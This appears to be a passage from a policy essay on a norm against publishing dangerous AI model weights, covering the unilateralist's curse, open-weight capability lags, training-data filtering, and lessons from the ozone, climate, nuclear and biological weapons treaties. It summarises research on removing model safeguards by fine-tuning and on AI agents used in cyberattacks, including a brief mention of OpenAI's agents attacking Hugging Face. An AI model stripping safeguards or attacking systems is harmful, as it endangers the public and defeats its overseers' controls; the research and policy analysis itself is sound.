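The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but developers read the same research and often use the same tests. If those tests miss a danger, all the developers may miss it. The table keeps each developer's chance of error at 10% and assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation between the errors | Chance that at least one of ten releases |
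|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 21% |
| 1 | 10% |

Correlated errors make a mistaken release less likely, but they also make second opinions less useful. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of the ten developers will wrongly approve a release only about once in 7,000 cases. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the vote will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as one developer deciding for everybody.

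Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They suggest three ways of doing this.

- **Share the evidence.** Developers could compare their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This may not produce agreement, and the evidence can itself be dangerous to share.
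- **Discount your own estimate.** A developer that wants to publish when nobody else does should suspect that its estimate is the most optimistic of the group. In one worked example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents only on estimates above 1.
- **Defer to the group.** Developers could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since height has nothing to do with optimism.

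National laws don't solve the problem when an action's effects cross borders, because the country that views the action most favourably will allow it. The current situation with open weights is close to this. A vote has a similar weakness, because a developer that is determined to publish can ignore the result.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history poses a problem for their principle, which seems to imply that Galileo should have deferred to the Church. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, or that past societies were so conformist that some rashness helped. A further reply, in the case of model weights, is that a developer who wrongly withholds them can still publish later but can't take them back once they are published.

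### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by a few months, but the lag depends on the ability:

| Ability | Who measured it | Open-weight models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
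| Long attacks on simulated networks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber skills overall | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Several | About 7 months |

None of these tests covers biological weapons. Raschka also counts only from the day a proprietary model became public, and developers may have had equally strong models in private before that.

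The lag of open-weight models behind the leading models isn't shrinking on every measure. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber skills through most of 2025. In general ability, Epoch AI's average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

A model that is only slightly behind in general ability can be much further behind in a dangerous skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the official account of that assessment. A model can also be less far behind in a dangerous skill than in general ability.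 When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, NIST judged its general ability similar to that of an American model from December, and its cyber ability similar to that of one from February.

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot leads on general ability and Z.ai on cyber skills. The best American one is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, about three months behind Moonshot's.

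Attackers already use models whose weights have been published. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine software written for testing a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster and more persistent than before, but that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. It did not say how many attackers used open models rather than resellers, so its report can't show how many attacks a norm against publishing weights would have prevented.

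Open models are appealing partly because of their price. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another open model, could turn those fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

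### How much delay an incomplete norm gives

When some developers don't follow a norm against publishing model weights, the norm delays public access to an ability only until one of them publishes a model that has it. If the leading developer reaches the ability at time t₀ and the first holdout publishes a model with it at time t₁, the delay is t₁ − t₀, regardless of how many other developers comply.

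Raschka's figures give a rough idea of the size. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Anthropic had released a model with the same score, and Ergo's came out 175 days after. Suppose those intervals stayed the same whoever joined the norm:

| Who keeps weights private | First to publish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anthropic | None |
| Only the companies whose best models are closed today | Moonshot | 2 months |
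| Every American company | Moonshot | 2 months |
| Every company except Amazon | Amazon | 6 months |
| Every company | Nobody | As long as the norm lasts |

An American norm would therefore gain almost no time at present, because Amazon isn't the first to publish. Persuading the Chinese developers but not Amazon would add about four months. For cyber skills, the closed companies' restraint already provides a longer delay, probably four to seven months.

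These delays could shrink if a holdout copies a closed model's answers or somebody steals its weights, and grow if chip controls slow the Chinese developers. The norm also becomes harder to maintain over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. More developers can then reach it, and each adds a chance of a misjudged release.

A few months can still help, because defenders can use this adaptation buffer to fix the systems that the new models can attack. Governments have done little to extend it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary cyber reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far.

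### Filtering dangerous material from training data

A developer could instead publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter that works in three steps:

1. A larger language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.
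2. A program searches every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents pass and stay in the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and rejects the ones it scores as dangerous.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged.

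The researchers then tested the models on biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. When the questions did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

More importantly, the filtered models resisted training that an attacker could use to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. One of the best of these safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but further training on even harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same Wikipedia training restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

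Computing power would not stop someone from going further. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or around $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data is the more likely obstacle, since the biology documents and test questions they used came from a project that cost over $200,000.

The filtered models could also answer well when given a passage containing the relevant dangerous information. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This matters because AI agents can search the web for such passages, although a person who can find the passage may gain little from having a model read it.

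The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it leaves open whether a frontier model could deduce the missing facts. Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a behaviour from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. Tice and colleagues later changed the behaviour of models of the same size by adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the training data. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out than biological knowledge, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

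Filtering also requires every developer that releases weights to comply, because attackers can download any capable model that is unfiltered, including those already in circulation. But filtering is a much smaller burden on a developer than giving up publication. If the smaller burden reduced each developer's chance of refusing from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of ten developers would refuse would fall from 65% to 18%.

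### The case for openness

Many supporters of open weights argue that one more open model adds little risk, because attackers already have other tools. The NCSC's report partly supports them, since the attackers it describes found no new kinds of weakness and could also buy illegal access to closed models. Gomes adds that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. However, OpenAI can monitor that service and close an attacker's account, which a developer can't do once the attacker has downloaded the model.

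The argument is also much stronger for some releases than for others. The first open model with a new dangerous ability could add a great deal of risk, while a model that only matches what people can already download adds little. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has recorded in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Publishing the weights of either model then would have given attackers abilities they did not have. Developers therefore need to compare each release with the best open model available, and a norm needs to cover only releases that are dangerously more capable than that model.

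Outside research is a better-supported benefit. AISI says some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study them. Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise than a hospital. Under a narrow norm, much of the research could continue on models a few months behind the frontier, but studying the newest abilities would require the developer's permission.

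Open weights also spread power more widely. Gomes cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the graphics chips used for AI. China and the United States together had almost as many of these centres as the rest of the world. A government or university elsewhere can download a model, adapt it to its own language and keep its data at home, and no foreign company can switch it off. A norm against publishing would take away some of this independence. But people who download weights still depend on the developer for new models. Almost nobody who uses Kimi could train its successor, and Moonshot can stop publishing at any time.

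Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open models may make people less safe. If a government restricts them without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and unapproved tools that nobody audits. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions on chips and tools that already exist, but it doesn't test a norm that stops a dangerous model from becoming public at all, because users can't switch to weights that nobody has released. His warning applies better to a norm that only some developers follow. If American companies stopped publishing weights, their users would probably move to Chinese models, which are already stronger.

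Gomes would rather keep models open and build the checks into the chips that run them, using hardware guarantees like those proposed for enforcing a slowdown. That would preserve most of the benefits of openness. But chips already in use are an obstacle here too, and he notes that people can now run compressed models on consumer hardware, so the checks would have to cover ordinary computers as well as data centres.

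## The ozone and climate treaties

A norm against publishing dangerous model weights works only if nearly every capable country takes part, and there is no world government to make countries join a treaty. Environmental negotiators have faced the same difficulty, with very different results. Every country in the world has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, and Canada later withdrew from it.

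### Why only three countries join

The economist Scott Barrett has a simple model of the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, supposes that any country may stay out of a treaty and still enjoy what the members achieve. Take ten identical countries that can each cut their pollution or carry on as before. A cut costs the country that makes it 2.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. If z countries make the cut, then

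- a country that cuts gets z − 2.5
- a country that does not cut gets z

No country will cut emissions alone, because it would lose 2.5 and gain only 1. But if all ten cut emissions, each ends up 7.5 better off than if none did.

In the model, countries first decide whether to join the treaty. The members then choose together whether to cut, while outsiders choose separately and never cut. Members cut only if there are at least three of them, because two would each lose 0.5 by cutting and three would each gain 0.5.

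| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the other two stop cutting | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3, because the other three continue | Yes |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9, because the other nine continue | Yes |

Three is therefore the only stable size. In general, it is the smallest whole number above c/d, where c is the cost of a cut and d is the benefit that one cut gives each member. This produces a discouraging pattern, because large treaties form only when there is little to gain from them:

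| Cost of a cut | Countries that join | Gain to each country if all ten cut | Share of the total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 30% |
| 5.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

The model assumes that countries are identical, that each makes the full cut or none, that everyone can see what the others do, and that members always keep their promises. It also leaves out payments and trade penalties. Barrett also studied a version in which members can cheat and the others can retaliate in later rounds. With these payoffs, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation is the same size in both versions. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider, so a threat strong enough to stop it leaving will also stop it cheating. In this theory, countries that stay out of a treaty are therefore a bigger problem than members that cheat.

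Negotiators might try to avoid the problem with a *minimum-participation clause*, under which a treaty takes effect only once a certain number of countries have ratified it. If the ten countries set the number at ten, a country that refuses gets nothing instead of 9. But the threat is hard to believe, because if one country refused, the other nine could still gain 6.5 each by going ahead, so they would rewrite the treaty. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require. He suggests that the clauses usually help countries to coordinate and do little to deter free riders. A country can ratify early, knowing that it will bear no costs until enough others have joined.

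### How the Montreal Protocol gained every country

In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, might be destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from non-essential sprays in 1978, and the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, according to an OECD history.

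The Montreal Protocol's minimum-participation clause required at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances (*Article 16*, as published by UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme). Neither eleven small countries nor a few large consumers could therefore have brought the treaty into force on their own. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

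The trade limits changed the incentives for countries outside the treaty. Under the original *Article 4*, members had a year to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, the poorer members could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Members would also draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. Amendments later applied the same limits to chemicals added to the treaty.

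Such limits can turn a small treaty into a universal one, as some invented figures show. In the ten-country example, a country gains 1.5 by staying out, because it avoids a cost of 2.5 and gives up a benefit of 1. Suppose each member's trade limits cost an outsider 0.3 and cost the member nothing. With three members, staying out costs 0.9, which is less than the gain of 1.5, so outsiders stay out. With six members it costs 1.8, so a seventh country joins, and each new member raises the cost for those still outside. A minimum-participation clause helps because it can bring in the first six together. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riding on the real treaty. The limits also reduced leakage.

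Trade limits alone did not persuade the poorer countries, which wanted cheap refrigeration and had done little to cause the problem. The Protocol gave those with low consumption of the controlled chemicals ten more years to comply. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund to pay for switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts its total grants at $4.5 billion, for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. The average of about $425,000 a project was a low price for getting the largest potential holdouts to join.

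The richer countries needed much less persuading. Barrett argues that the gains from cooperation, in his sense, were small because the benefit of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring over $1.3 trillion in benefits even if the country acted alone, mostly from avoiding deaths from skin cancer. In the model, this is like a cut that costs less than 1, which a country makes without any treaty.

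Substitutes kept the cost of giving up CFCs low. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called for international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) took over many of the old uses. They don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members amended the treaty to reduce them too.

All 197 countries now belong to the Protocol, and they have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it set out to control. Its supporters can't say how much the trade limits, payments and substitutes each contributed, because they arrived within a few years of one another. The timing of China's and India's decisions is fairly good evidence that the payments helped. The treaty may also survive losing a powerful supporter. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* predicts that any shocks from recent changes in US policy will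 be "significant but not fatal".

### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

Even universal membership did not prevent cheating. Members reported producing no CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, after 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make foam.

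Matthew Rigby and colleagues then traced much of the gas with measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. In a 2019 paper they calculated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The source of the rest is uncertain, because few monitoring stations elsewhere were placed to detect it.

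China inspected foam factories and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, slightly below their level before the rise.

The cheating went on for about five years before scientists reported it, and most of it stopped within the next two years. The damage was limited because the ozone layer is largely a summation good. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was about 4% of annual CFC-11 emissions at their 1980s peak, so the violation undid only a small part of what the other members had achieved. With dangerous model weights, a single breach could undo everything the other actors had achieved by complying.

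Violations were also easier to detect than they would be for AI. Wind carries CFC-11 across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure Chinese emissions without China's permission. A secret training run emits no distinctive gas that other countries could measure. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

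### The Kyoto Protocol

Kyoto's negotiators copied Montreal's two-part threshold. Their treaty could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. But the negotiators left out Montreal's trade limits, and Barrett considers the lack of any mechanism to deter free riders the crucial difference between the treaties. Harstad writes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that 35 countries accepted an average cut of 5% from 1990 levels for the first period, from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets.

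In July 1997, five months before the final negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

Kyoto's threshold then gave Russia a veto. The United States produced 36% of the industrial countries' emissions in 1990 and Russia produced 17%, so if neither ratified, the treaty could reach only 47% and would never take effect. Russia ratified it in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. A high threshold protects countries from having to act while others hold back, but it also lets the last country needed ask for concessions.

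A threshold that counts countries can cause long delays too. In 2012, Kyoto's members agreed on a second round of cuts, which would take effect once three-quarters of them had accepted it. They accepted it so slowly that the round took effect only on its last day, 31 December 2020.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. By 2009 they were 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the government announced that it would withdraw, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on emission credits from other countries. Members had to give a year's notice, so Canada's withdrawal took effect two weeks before the end of the first commitment period. The treaty's penalty for missing a target was a deeper cut in the next period, which a country could avoid by leaving.

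Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all the countries that stayed in the treaty had met their first-period targets, though some did so by buying credits. Several met them easily because the collapse of Soviet-era industry had already reduced their emissions far below the 1990 level. This fits Barrett's view that getting countries to participate is harder than getting them to comply.

Researchers disagree about how much difference the treaty made. They have to estimate what emissions would have been without it, usually by comparing members with similar countries that had no targets:

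- Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found that countries with targets reduced their domestic emissions by about 7%, but not their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods.
- Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found very little evidence that the treaty reduced emissions in the major countries with targets.
- Nada Maamoun (2019) estimated that the members' emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been.

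Even the favourable estimates cover only a minority of the world's emissions. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990. Aichele and Felbermayr's result also clearly shows leakage, which the Montreal Protocol's trade limits were designed to prevent.

### Two experiments on disaster thresholds

Barrett's model assumes that the benefit grows steadily with each cut. Climate change may also have a threshold beyond which a catastrophe occurs, and fear of crossing it could make countries cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten.

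Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip gave each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. In some groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold afterwards, between 100 and 200 chips. In others, it set the loss, between €10 and €20.

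When students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, and uncertainty about the loss did not make them less successful. The 20 groups that did not know the threshold proposed higher targets, averaging about 167 chips, but bought only about 80. Catastrophe was certain for 16 of these groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. Mengesha applies these results to AI and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but the experiment found this only for the location.

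The reason is that an extra chip is worth less to its buyer when the threshold is uncertain. If nine students have bought 15 chips each and the threshold is known to be 150, the tenth can prevent a loss of €15 by spending €6. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05 return. The chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the whole group, so the students faced an ordinary free-rider problem.

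By the same calculation, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour was highly sensitive to such a dividing line, and that a range from 140 to 160 chips was enough to make groups fail. But an uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to research cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

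Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2021) ran a similar experiment in Vienna, reported in *All It Takes Is One*, and added a weakest-link version. Ten people had to contribute 150 tokens together in the summation version and 15 tokens each in the weakest-link version. When the threshold was uncertain, it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens for the group, or from 10 to 20 for each person. The table gives the average chance of avoiding the disaster.

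| Experiment | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, summation | 80% | 1% |
| Carlsson and colleagues, summation | 60% | 50% |
| Carlsson and colleagues, weakest link | 90% | 15% |

The two summation results conflict. In Vienna most people kept their pledges, while in the German experiment most people facing an uncertain threshold contributed less than they had promised. The German students had played five practice rounds and may have learned from them not to trust one another. Expensive contributions also cost twice as much in the German experiment. The finding that summation goods collapse under uncertainty is therefore less secure than the first experiment suggested.

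The weakest-link result is more worrying for measures such as a norm against publishing weights. Average contributions barely changed when the threshold became uncertain, but a few people gave little or nothing, which was enough to make their groups fail. Pledges helped most in the weakest-link groups. With a known threshold, they raised the success rate from 30% to 90%, compared with 30% to 60% in the summation groups. So even unenforceable promises may be worth collecting, although the behaviour of students with a few euros at stake is a poor guide to that of governments.

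### How far AI resembles the ozone case

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international institution to oversee advanced AI, cites the phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious about the comparison. It attributes the protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made the treaty attractive to developing countries. It argues that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors, and has more immediate effects on competition.

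The ozone treaty was manageable because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. AI chip production is similarly concentrated, with a few companies and countries controlling its chokepoints. Members of an AI treaty could therefore restrict trade with non-members. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would deny them chips. Blomquist and colleagues compare common standards for assessing AI safety to the CFC rules, which needed both the countries that produced the chemicals and those that consumed them to take part.

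However, trade limits work best against countries that depend on trade with the members. Nearly all the big producers and markets for CFCs were in the Montreal Protocol from early on. The United States and China are each much harder to isolate, and they are the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would comply with an AI agreement. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain.

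Payments could probably bring in many of the countries that use AI but don't develop it. Blomquist and colleagues expect some of them to worry that safety rules will slow their development, as they worried about limits on emissions. Access to models or computing power could ease that concern, much as the Multilateral Fund did. Paying the leading country to stop is much harder, because it would give up its lead over a rival, which money can't replace.

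Scientific agreement is weaker for AI too. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would take the danger about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. But he notes that they may want to prevent different things, such as rogue AI, engineered pandemics, military instability or unemployment, and so disagree about when to relax the limits. Ozone negotiators, by contrast, had one chemical process to stop and could measure the ozone hole.

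The two treaties differ most in what a country gains by acting alone, and for AI safety that gain depends on the measure. Alignment methods that cost a company little are similar to CFC substitutes, since a developer may adopt them for its own benefit and a treaty only has to bring in the rest. A long slowdown is closer to Kyoto, because there is no substitute for a more capable model and a country that stops alone may only give another the lead.

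An AI treaty might also have to let members leave much faster. Finke recommends four months' notice, a third of what Kyoto required, because companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time. With a longer notice period, members could still be bound by the limits when a country outside the treaty caught up with them. But if one member decides to race, four months' notice gives the others only that long to persuade it to stay.

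## The nuclear and biological weapons treaties

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol openly, but a state can also stay in a treaty and break it in secret. Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The nuclear treaty has provided considerable protection even though four nuclear-armed states are outside it. The biological convention did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its founders, from building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

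### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Reuters' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) explains that these are the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and that they agreed to take steps towards giving up their arsenals. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get help with nuclear power.

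The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. It concentrates on enriched uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one or the other and both are hard to make. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice within about a month if a state diverts 8 kg of separated plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Either amount is roughly enough for one bomb.

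For a long time the inspectors checked little beyond what states declared. Iraq, a member, ran a secret enrichment programme for about nine years, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs to test for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have accepted it.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Soon after inspections began in 1992, samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, but suspended the notice a day before it expired. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, claiming that only one day of the notice period remained, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Governments had 14 years' warning from the inspectors but did not prevent the test.

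Iran may be the next to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board voted in September 2026 to refer it to the UN Security Council. On 10 November, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reported Iran's assurance that it had not suspended its commitments. Two days later, the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider withdrawal, arguing that repeated threats against Iran had left it no reason to put its hopes in international institutions (刁 and 沙达提, 2026, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*). By 23 November, Iran's parliament had registered bills to withdraw (Церковный, 2026, *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*).

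The same dispute kept the members from agreeing on a final document at their review conference in May, the third in a row to end without one. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticising Iran, while Iran wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under inspection. Inspections continue without such a document, but a member whose inspected sites are attacked may decide that membership is worth little.

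### Protection despite nuclear-armed outsiders

India, Pakistan and Israel are holdouts that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea is a defector that broke the treaty and later left it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. About 30 states have explored building them at some time, and ten have succeeded, including South Africa, which dismantled its six weapons and joined the treaty in 1991.

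One crude way to measure the protection is to count the pairs of nuclear-armed states that could fight each other. With n such states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Nuclear-armed states | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 5, if nobody else had built a bomb | 10 |
| 9, as today | 36 |
| 15, Kennedy's low figure | 105 |
| 25, Kennedy's high figure | 300 |

If no state beyond the original five had acquired nuclear weapons, there would be 290 fewer pairs of nuclear states than in a world with 25 such states. The actual outcome avoided 264 of those pairs, or 91%. Compared with a world of 15 nuclear states, it avoided 73% of the avoidable pairs. The pairs are not equally dangerous. Britain and France are unlikely to fight, while India and Pakistan have fought several times.

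It is uncertain how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Many states did not want a bomb or could not afford one. The United States also protected its allies, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that the NPT worked because the great powers made it a pillar of their foreign policies, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. It also attributes much of the restraint to international norms. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) found that joining the treaty made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the greater readiness of uninterested states to join.

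The nuclear non-proliferation treaty can tolerate holdouts because each new nuclear state adds to the danger without making everyone else's restraint pointless. The way the weapons spread suggests that non-proliferation is roughly a summation good. India's bomb did not give Brazil one, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once it is published. Some spread between states has still occurred, as when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

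Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the tenth state to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first did. The great powers therefore lose little if one small state cheats, and the treaty preserves their own advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the most feasible international arrangement for AI is a similar one, in which a few states would keep the most powerful systems, agree on how to use them, and share the benefits with everyone else.

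But that arrangement leaves the biggest arsenals in place. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had 12,241 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, of which the four outsiders held 490, or 4%. An AI version would likewise leave the United States and China free to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that it would not be enough if the leading states still gained from taking dangerous risks.

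### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has almost as many members as the NPT, but no inspectors. The IAEA employs about 2,500 people, while the BWC's support unit has usually had three or four. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

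The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official texts. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of vaccines and other medical products. Its scientists secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year of wartime production.

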